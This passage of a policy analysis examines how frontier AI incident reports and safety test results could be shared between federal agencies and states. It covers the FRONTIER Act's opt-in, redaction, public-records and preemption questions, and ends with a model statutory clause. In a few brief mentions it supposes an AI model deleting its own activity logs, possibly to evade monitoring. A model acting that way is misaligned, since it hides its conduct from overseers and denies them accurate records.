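The dispute doesn't justify withholding news of a stolen model or a dangerous test result from the office that has to respond. Congress can limit what states regulate without cutting them off from information, as it did with chemicals. The 2016 act that expanded the EPA's power to displace state chemical rules also required the agency to share confidential information with qualifying states. An AI law could do both, though its wording would matter. To qualify under the chemicals law, a state must be administering or enforcing a law. If Congress copied that condition and also preempted most state AI laws,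 states might have to rely on their emergency-response or consumer-protection laws to justify a request.

The workable safeguard is a limit on use, like the one California should ask a federal agency to sign.

#### Models used nationwide

A popular AI model is available in every state on the same day, so all fifty state governments could plausibly claim to need the same safety file. By contrast, a contaminated food shipment goes to particular shops, and a state-chartered bank has a home state.

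The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of offices that receive a file. If each state office had an independent 1% chance of leaking the file in a year, sharing it with three offices would create about a 3% chance of at least one leak, and sharing it with fifty would create about a 39% chance. The 1% is invented, and a real office's chance could be much higher or lower.

Nationwide use is therefore a reason to tell more states about a danger and to give fewer of them the technical file.

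#### Uneven expertise

State bank supervisors have examined banks since the nineteenth century, but state AI offices are new. An emergency-management agency may have nobody who can judge whether a model's deleted log entries are a bug or an attempt to evade monitoring. Mitch and colleagues list leadership and institutional capacity among four elements that a security regime needs, and find that regimes work less well when one of the four is underdeveloped.

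A state shouldn't lose access merely because its programme is small. The EPA takes a fairer approach by judging each state on whether its laws and procedures can protect the information. CAISI could use the same test and also ask who will interpret the file. If the state has nobody to do this, CAISI could send a plain-language summary and offer a call with one of its testers. Commissioning a few state specialists, as the FDA does, would give states experts to consult, but CAISI would probably need new legal authority to do so.

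States could also accept more responsibility for mistakes. Under the U.S. Code section *Information*, a state that wants confidential data for an audit of federal oil and gas royalties must accept liability for wrongful disclosure and restrict the data to people directly involved in the audit who need to know. Developers might find that more reassuring than more promises. A small state might refuse to accept liability of unknown size for a leaked model secret, so a cap would probably be necessary.

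#### Information that changes quickly

The EPA protects many confidentiality claims for ten years before the company has to renew them, and CEII designations last up to five years. AI safety information can go out of date much faster. A developer might fix a weakness a week after CAISI finds it, or release a new version of the model to which the test result no longer applies. If a state then had to wait out a 15-day company notice period after approval, it could receive accurate information about a model no longer in use.

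This is a reason to share results faster, under terms agreed in advance, and to label each one with the model version, the test date and any later fix. Secrecy periods could also be shorter for weaknesses that the developer has fixed. Prompts that also work on other companies' models should stay protected, so CAISI should check for that before it stops protecting a prompt.

### Why removing a company's name may not hide it

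Officials can try to protect a company's reputation by removing its name from a report before sharing or publishing it. This can work well in an industry with thousands of firms. It works less well for frontier AI because few companies train frontier models, so each extra fact about an incident rules out a large share of them.

In a hypothetical case, eight large developers file reports in California. The state announces that one of them found a model deleting its own activity logs, and adds three facts that seem harmless. For comparison, the last column applies the same proportions to the roughly 1,600 organizations that took part in the bulk power system in 2011.

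| What a reader knows | AI developers that fit | Power-system participants that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The organization is in the regulated group | 8 | 1,600 |
| It uses the system to write software internally | 6 | 1,200 |
| It also reported the incident in New York and Illinois | 5 | 1,000 |
| It withdrew the system in the first week of March | 1 | 200 |

The official hasn't named the developer, but a reporter who knows which company withdrew its coding model that week can identify it. In the larger industry, the same facts would leave 200 possibilities. Even before the last clue, the chance of guessing the developer correctly had risen from one in eight to one in five.

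Totals can also identify a company. If California reported three incidents for the year and New York reported two, a reader might wonder which developer filed only in California. If just one developer fell outside New York's act, the answer would be fairly obvious, assuming the two states counted in the same way. A developer can also subtract its own reports from a state's total. If it filed one of two, it knows that one of its seven rivals filed the other, and it may learn which one through industry gossip.

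The EPA has faced a similar problem with chemicals. When exact production totals would reveal a company's confidential figures, the U.S. Code lets the agency publish ranges instead. It also requires a company that wants to hide a chemical's identity to supply a generic name, and the EPA gives the chemical a unique identifier so that readers can track it across documents. Ranges would suit AI incident statistics. Permanent identifiers would be risky in a group of eight developers, because a reader who connected "Developer 4" with one incident could identify that developer in every other document.

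The public learns very little from a range of "zero to four incidents" when there are only eight developers. California cannot reliably hide a company's identity without giving the public less information. It could combine several years of reports or leave out the month and the type of model, but readers would then learn about problems later and in less detail.

Two governments can avoid most of this trade-off. California can name the developer in a confidential report to CAISI, which then knows whom to call and can tell whether New York has reported the same incident. If California leaves the name out, it should still require CAISI to keep the rest of the report confidential, because CAISI's testers could probably work out the name quickly.

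## Writing a sharing rule for frontier AI

California has to negotiate confidentiality terms with CAISI because no statute sets them. Congress could set them for every state at once. The most developed attempt is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require developers to report safety incidents to the Commerce Department and let state attorneys general sign up to receive the reports. It would also stop states from requiring their own reports.

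The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same two members released on 4 June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the two members divided up the draft because it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The June draft would already have let state attorneys general opt in to receiving every audit and assessment report, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The July bill shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes, and three of its four types of reportable incident do not require harm. A developer would therefore have to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt, which no state law now requires.

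### What a state would receive

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receives the reports. The opt-in for state attorneys general, in sections 4(i) and 5(k), covers incident reports from every frontier developer and several documents that only bigger companies must produce. "Large" developers must hire an auditor each year to check whether they followed their own safety framework. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a federally licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

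| Document | When it is due | Version for opted-in states | Express FOIA exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | As filed | No |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Normally every three months | As filed | No |
| Annual compliance audit | 30 days after the developer receives it | Redacted | No |
| Licensed assessor's report | At least every six months | Unclear | Yes |
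| Assessor's supplemental report | Seven days after the assessor finds that an earlier conclusion no longer holds | Probably as filed | Yes |

Most states would gain a lot from this rule, because only three have laws that require incident reports and the other 47 could receive reports by signing up. A federal official who shared information would also have a much stronger defense under the Trade Secrets Act, because a statute would provide for the transfer.

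But the opt-in might never start. Attorneys general would opt in "pursuant to" federal regulations, and section 3(e) says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for three other sets of rules but none for these. An administration that disliked state involvement could decline to write them. States could sue, with a decent argument that Congress meant the opt-in to work. A drafter can avoid the lawsuit by making the right take effect on a fixed date, with or without regulations.

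### Choosing the recipients

Every state has an attorney general, whose staff know how to handle confidential evidence and can enforce the law, but attorneys general do not usually run emergency responses. In California, the Office of Emergency Services does that, and it could not opt in under the bill. A drafter could instead let the governor choose, as the nuclear rules partly do, or have the attorney general opt in and name the office that will read the reports. The second option keeps one official responsible for the reports while sending them to people who can act on them.

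The choice of which federal department receives reports also matters. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a rival bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would send incident reports to DHS within 15 days. If Congress passed both bills, a developer might report the same theft to two federal departments, only one of which would have to share it with states.

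### Automatic or requested transfer

The main argument for sharing reports automatically is that a state can't request a report it doesn't know exists. The argument for sharing them only on request is that this produces fewer copies, and so fewer leaks.

The two methods work well together if the federal office automatically sends every participating state a short notice and gives the full report to states that explain why they need it. The FRONTIER Act appears to provide for automatic transfer of whole reports, but it sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to forward them. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours, but the Under Secretary could then take a month to forward the report to Ohio.

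Under a third method, the developer sends each state a copy of its report when it files with the federal government, as New York's act requires of developers that follow a federal standard. No federal official could then delay the report. But the developer would have to trust dozens of states to keep the report secure, so direct filing works better as a fallback for when the federal office misses its deadline.

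### Full or redacted copies

A full report lets a state check the developer's account. A redacted one does less damage if it leaks. The bill doesn't clearly choose between them for the licensed assessors' reports, because three subsections point in different directions:

- Section 5(j) requires the developer to send opted-in attorneys general a redacted copy.
- Section 5(k) lets them receive reports under subsection (f), which deals with the report as the assessor submits it, before any redaction.
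- Section 5(n) gives access to unredacted reports and supporting materials to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General, and doesn't mention the states.

A developer would rely on section 5(n), because Congress would have listed who may see the full version and left the states out. It could add that section 5(j) lets a state attorney general challenge excessive redactions, a power she would hardly need if she already had the full text. The state's best reply is that 5(k) must mean something more than 5(j). The developer would probably win on the six-monthly reports, but the state has the better case on supplemental reports, because the bill includes them in the opt-in and does not provide for a redacted version.

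Challenging a redaction may not achieve much either. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was proper, but the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to restore improperly redacted text, and it gives the state no right to appeal.

The incident reports raise a smaller problem. Section 4 lets developers redact what they publish, but they don't publish these reports, so states should receive them complete. However, the Under Secretary must limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know", and a cautious official could cite that phrase to withhold some or all of a report. One sentence confirming that a participating state's named readers have a specific need to know would prevent the dispute.

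### Permitted uses

A rule could let states use reports only to prevent harm, to prevent harm and enforce the law, or for any lawful purpose. Limiting use to prevention encourages frank reporting, and the Frontier Model Forum's members chose a similar limit for the information they exchange. But they share that information voluntarily, whereas companies must submit legally required reports even if states can use them for enforcement. A state that couldn't use a required report as evidence would have to demand the same facts from the company again.

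The case against allowing every use is that developers would write as little as possible in incident reports, because a state might use a report in a dispute over data-centre taxes or give it to lawyers suing the company for damages.

The FRONTIER Act does not restrict how states use shared information. Some enforcement use is clearly intended, since an attorney general who has opted in may sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A sensible middle rule would let states use the information for emergency response, enforcement of the federal act, and cases about false safety statements. For any other purpose, the state would have to obtain its own copy. Documents that developers give CAISI voluntarily should be shared on narrower terms, which a consent clause can set.

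### Onward sharing

An attorney general who receives a report may want to show it to the state police, another state's attorney general or an outside law firm. States hire private firms for large cases, sometimes for a share of the winnings, and such a firm may also represent people suing the developer. The bill neither permits nor forbids sharing the report with any of these parties.

A complete ban on sharing the information further would be too strict, because the attorney general's lawyers can't repair a hospital's network. Requiring federal consent each time the state shares it would keep control in one place, but it would also give a veto over the state's investigation to a federal office that is in court against the state. A list of named readers avoids both problems. The state can put its emergency office and an outside expert on the list, and anyone on it accepts the same duties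 as the attorney general. Other states can sign up for themselves.

### Public-records requests

Section 5(r) exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that developers and assessors give the Under Secretary "pursuant to this section", meaning section 5. It doesn't cover incident reports and internal-use summaries, which come under section 4. It also doesn't cover the unredacted originals of documents that developers publish with redactions under section 4, which they must also send to the Under Secretary. The agency could still claim Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, and the bill's promise of a confidential reporting channel would support that claim. A requester would answer that Congress could have written a similar exemption for these files but didn't.

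Even the exemption the bill does contain has a technical flaw. FOIA's Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, but since 2009 any new statute must specifically cite that paragraph, 5 U.S.C. § 552(b)(3), to qualify. Section 5(r) cites only section 552. A court might honor Congress's evident purpose anyway, but the full citation would be easy to add.

The state's copy is less protected from disclosure. Federal law bars the release of grid-security information under state law, but the bill has no equivalent, and SB 53's exemption doesn't clearly cover copies received from the federal government. A state with no frontier AI law would have to rely on any exemptions it has for trade secrets or open investigations. An exemption for records that federal law protects might not apply either, because nothing in section 4 prohibits a state from releasing an incident report.

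A drafter can let each state's public-records law govern and share only with states whose laws protect the records well enough, as the EPA does for chemicals, or can override state law for these records. The first option respects states' own decisions about open government. Overriding state law applies one rule everywhere and spares federal officials from studying fifty public-records laws, so it suits incident reports that must be shared within a day.

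### Privilege, security and notice

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on attorney-client privilege, although it gives licensed assessors access to "unredacted materials" and the Under Secretary access to the materials supporting their reports. A company might have to decide whether those materials include its lawyers' memos. Congress could exclude privileged documents from the duty to disclose. That rule would be simple, but it would tempt companies to have their lawyers handle bad news so that it stays privileged. Congress could instead require disclosure and preserve the privilege afterward, as it has for banks. Governments would then see more, provided the clause also covers later transfers to a state. For incident reports, which need only facts, excluding privileged documents is enough.

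The bill requires rules for submitting assessments securely and permits rules for sending reports securely to states, but it sets no standard for protecting reports after they arrive. States could promise to be careful, certify in advance that they meet a published standard, or read the documents on a federal system without downloading them. A promise is the quickest option but provides the least assurance. Reading on a federal system leaves fewer copies to steal, but it also lets the federal government see which documents each state is reading, which a state preparing a lawsuit may dislike. The best arrangement is probably to require certification from every state and make the most dangerous passages available only on the federal system.

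Under the bill, developers would receive no notice when a state gets an incident report. Letting a company object before each transfer makes sense when a state wants a chemical formula for a water study, but an automatic alert can't wait 15 days for objections. A public list of participating states would give developers most of the warning they need. Developers should also be told when a state gets the full report, and told promptly when anyone demands it or the state suspects a breach.

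### Emergencies

The bill's emergency provisions could leave states uninformed about the most dangerous incidents. A developer must report an imminent risk of death or serious injury within 24 hours to a law-enforcement agency with jurisdiction. The ordinary duty to tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours applies "except as provided in" the paragraph that creates this emergency duty. Read literally, that exception may mean that a developer that has told law enforcement never has to tell the Under Secretary. The opt-in covers reports submitted to the Under Secretary, so the states would miss the incident too. The sponsors surely meant to require both reports, and the text should make that explicit.

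The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would have to notify congressional committees within three days, but would not have to publish provisional orders or tell any state about an order. California's emergency office could learn from the news that the federal government had suspended a model that California hospitals use. Sending participating states a short notice of each order would fix that.

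### Penalties

The bill punishes developers heavily but contains no penalty for a state official who leaks a report. Congress could leave discipline to the states, suspend access for a state that breaks the rules, or extend a criminal penalty to everyone who receives the information, as federal chemicals law does. Suspending access is easier, but it punishes a state's residents for one official's mistake, so a suspended state should still receive warnings.

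State enforcement has a limit of its own. If the US Attorney General sues over the same violation, a state's pending case stops until the federal one ends. That prevents two governments from collecting twice. It also means that a weak federal case could block a strong state one. (Section 4's version of this rule contains a wrong cross-reference, to the state's power to sue instead of the federal one.)

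### Expiry

An expiry date can apply to the program or to the secrecy of each document. A cybersecurity information-sharing law expired in 2025 during a budget fight, so a program that states rely on for warnings shouldn't end on a fixed date without a clause protecting the information they already hold. Keeping each document secret permanently is simple, but it would hide mistakes long after disclosing them could help an attacker. Three years of confidentiality, renewable passage by passage, would usually outlast the weakness a document describes. The bill sets no end date for confidentiality.

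### How section 9 could close the states' own channels

States could tolerate most of these gaps if they still received their own reports from developers, but Section 9 would probably end that reporting. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including "the reporting by a developer to any State" of safety or security incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

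All three laws will probably be in force by the time Congress could pass the bill, so a state could argue that the duties they impose aren't "new". The word could also mean duties beyond those in the federal act, in which case a state law that repeats the federal duty would survive. Courts tend to give a sponsor's summary limited weight, but this one states the purpose plainly, and the ban on "enforcing" as well as adopting laws suggests that the sponsors wanted to reach existing ones. If Congress means to displace SB 53, it should specify a date or name the law.

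The problem is worse because Section 9 has no delayed start and would apply on the day the president signed the bill. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system, but no deadline for the state opt-in. For up to six months, a developer might not have to file an ordinary incident report with anyone, and the states might wait much longer for the opt-in. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, asked Congress in a statement carried by Capitol Releases to make sure that state laws are not displaced "until their federal replacements are ready".

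Some channels would stay open:

- An attorney general could still subpoena a developer under a general consumer-protection law, because section 9 preserves laws that don't target AI developers.
- Developers could still volunteer reports, since the section restricts only what states may require.
- Employees could probably still warn a state. The section covers reporting "by a developer", and an engineer who calls the attorney general isn't the developer. A company might nonetheless attack the state's rules on internal whistleblower procedures as new obligations.

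The channel for employee reports would matter more than it does now. ARI objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation of the new federal rules.

### What Congress can require of a state

Congress can regulate developers and displace state laws that regulate them, but it has less power over state governments. Under the Supreme Court's anti-commandeering doctrine, it can't order a state to enact a law or make state officials run a federal program.

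*Reno v. Condon* (2000) strongly supports Congress's power to impose confidentiality rules on files shared with states. South Carolina let people obtain drivers' personal details from its motor-vehicle department, and a federal privacy law prohibited most such disclosures. The state argued that the law unconstitutionally commandeered it. A unanimous Court disagreed because the law regulated states as the owners of databases and didn't require them to pass laws or help enforce federal rules against private citizens. A federal ban on states releasing AI incident reports under their public-records laws would work the same way.

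The Court also noted that the privacy law applied to private resellers of the data as well as to states, and it didn't decide whether a law aimed only at states would be valid. A sharing rule is therefore legally safer if it binds every recipient, including federal contractors and private experts.

Making a state hand over its own files is harder. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a federal requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. The government had cited other federal laws that require state officials to report information, but the majority treated those as a different issue because they didn't force states to administer a federal program. Justice O'Connor, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the Court wasn't deciding whether purely ministerial reporting duties, such as reporting missing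 children, were invalid.

Suppose Congress ordered California to forward every SB 53 report to Commerce within a day. The federal government would argue that forwarding a file is ministerial. California would reply that its staff must find the report, weigh the risks that state law names and protect the employees involved. It would add that Washington is using a state program to avoid building its own. Later cases don't settle the point. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) strengthened the anti-commandeering doctrine by striking down a law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. Several trial courts then held that Congress couldn't bar cities from withholding immigration information from federal officials, but in 2020 the federal appeals court in New York rejected one of those rulings.

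Congress can avoid the question by requiring the developer to file with the federal government directly, which raises no commandeering problem, or by offering states money to forward their reports. The FRONTIER Act's opt-in is also safe, since a state can decline it. Congress may attach conditions to files that a state chooses to accept, and strict conditions are easier to defend when a state that refuses them loses nothing it already had. Section 9 weakens that defence politically, because a state that declined the federal terms would still lose its own reports. However, the Court has long allowed Congress to offer states a choice between following federal standards and having federal law displace their own.

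*Murphy* also affects how Congress should write section 9, because a valid preemption clause must regulate private parties, not state legislatures. "No State may adopt" sounds like an order to a legislature, but the Court explained that it judges such wording by its effect, which here is to free developers from state duties. Rewriting the clause as a right of developers would remove the doubt about its validity.

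### The positions on federal and state roles

The sponsors want one set of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, warns against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Trahan's office says the preemption in the July bill matches the functions the bill takes over.

OpenAI has asked both federal and state governments for compatible rules. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, it proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with federal testers or had signed the European Union's code of practice. That proposal could have left California relying on federal testers for information without any right to receive it. A year later, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the state opt-in.

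The wider industry's position is easier to find. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel Keith covered that preemption isn't a goal in itself and that companies need a harmonized national approach. His group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), most of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

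The figure has little to do with incident reports, whatever its value for AI law in general. Few companies train frontier models, and reportable incidents should be rare. The three states also ask for the same four items, so a developer can send them all the same page. The cost argument is stronger for audits, because different standards could require a developer to pay several firms to examine the same safeguards.

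State legislators mostly object to losing the power to respond. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter on 16 June opposing the June draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws and warning that industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, told the December panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Section 9 of the July bill covers fewer subjects than the June freeze but has no end date. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so he could probably accept a federal reporting system more readily than a ban on state ones.

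Other critics support the federal duties but object to how much state law the draft would displace. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argued on the same panel as Fiefia that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

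The critics are right about incident reports. Sending a second copy is very little extra work for a developer, and it protects a state if the federal office is slow, understaffed or hostile. The sponsors have a better case for a single set of audits.

### Trahan's rewrite

Trahan has moved towards her critics since the midterm elections. On 19 November she released a new section-by-section summary in which section 9 becomes floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws that are more protective. Lau and colleagues cite Politico's report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan's office had not released the full text by 29 November.

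A federal floor might not preserve the states' reporting channels. California's 15-day deadline and the three states' injury condition for stolen weights are both weaker than the July bill's terms, so the state duties would be preempted in a line-by-line comparison. A state would argue that a duty to tell the state is itself an extra protection, because a federal report doesn't guarantee that state officials hear of the incident. The published descriptions of the rewrite don't settle this. Broadband Breakfast also raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". If the Commerce Department decides, the same office that controls whether federal reports are shared with a state could also end that state's own reporting requirement.

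The rule could let a state require a copy of any report that a developer files with the federal government, so no one would have to compare the two laws.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Trahan could pass her version through the House without Obernolte, though President Trump could veto it. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't leave AI guardrails until 2028, when voters will elect Trump's successor.

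Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a competing bill on testing, auditing and disclosure with a federal floor. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a separate plan from two Democrats and a Republican on the day Trahan released her summary. An official who wants a workable sharing rule should send proposed wording to all of these offices.

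### A model clause

The clause below could replace section 4(i) of the July bill. It covers only incident reports. "Recipient" means anyone, inside or outside government, who receives information under the clause.

> (1) **Participation.** A State participates when its Attorney General names the offices and individuals who will read reports and certifies that they meet the security standard for federal staff. This section takes effect without regulations.
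>
> (2) **Notice.** Within 24 hours of receiving an incident report, the Under Secretary shall send every participating State the developer's name, the model, the type of incident and any immediate danger.
>
> (3) **Full report.** Within two working days after a State explains in writing why it needs the full report, the Under Secretary shall send it to the State's named readers. The Under Secretary may withhold a passage only to prevent serious harm to public safety or national security, and shall describe each cut. If the Under Secretary misses a deadline, the developer shall send the overdue notice or report at the State's request.
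>
> (4) **Use.** A recipient may use the information only to prevent or respond to harm, to enforce this Act, or to bring a case about a false statement on a model's safety.
>
> (5) **Onward sharing.** A recipient may share the information only with other named readers, with a court under seal, or, as far as necessary, with a person who can prevent death, serious injury or major damage.
>
> (6) **Public records and privilege.** The information is exempt from disclosure under section 552(b)(3) of title 5, United States Code, and no recipient may release it under any State, local or tribal public-records law. Providing the information does not waive any privilege or trade secret protection.
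>
> (7) **Notice to the developer.** The Under Secretary shall tell the developer which States have the full report. A recipient shall tell the developer and the Under Secretary of any demand for the report or any suspected breach within one day.
>
> (8) **Penalties.** A recipient who knowingly discloses information in violation of this section may be fined, imprisoned for up to one year, or both. After a serious breach, the Under Secretary may suspend a State's access to full reports but not to notices.
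>
> (9) **Duration.** These protections last three years for each report. The Under Secretary may renew them for any passage that could still cause harm. They remain in force if this Act is repealed.
>
> (10) **State laws.** This Act does not displace a State's requirement to report incidents until that State has had the opportunity to participate for 180 days. A State may always require a developer to send it a copy of a report filed under this Act, and that copy has the same protections.

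Suppose a developer in Seattle discovers on a Monday that an intruder has copied the weights of its coding model. Nobody has been hurt. The developer reports the theft to Commerce on Wednesday morning, and by Thursday morning thirty participating states have the notice.

Ohio's Attorney General has named two readers, and one of them works in the state's homeland security office. This reader has been following a series of break-ins at hospitals in Cleveland, and she asks for the full report to see whether the attackers are using the stolen model. By Monday she has everything except a paragraph about a flaw that the developer hasn't yet repaired. The Under Secretary describes the missing paragraph as "method of entry". The report lists the file names the intruder used, and two of them match file names from the hospital break-ins. Paragraph 5 lets her give those names to the hospitals' security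 staff immediately, even though the staff aren't on Ohio's list, and she doesn't need the missing paragraph to do so.

A local newspaper then asks Ohio for the report. The state refuses under paragraph 6, without having to search its own law for an exemption, and tells the developer the same day. A law firm suing the developer on behalf of its customers also subpoenas the report. The clause doesn't cancel the subpoena, but the developer hears about it in time to ask the judge to seal the report.

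Ohio's lawyers notice that, a week after its logs recorded the intrusion, the company assured customers in writing that nobody had ever accessed its weights. They may use the report in a false-statement case, but not to reopen the tax break on the company's data centre in Columbus, even if the report also suggests that the building is half empty.

The notice is the weakest part of the arrangement, because thirty offices now know that a named company has lost its most valuable asset, and someone in one of them may well tell a reporter. Leaving out the name would protect the company for a few days at most, and Ohio's hospitals would not know whose model to look for. So Commerce should warn the developer to have its own statement ready by Thursday.
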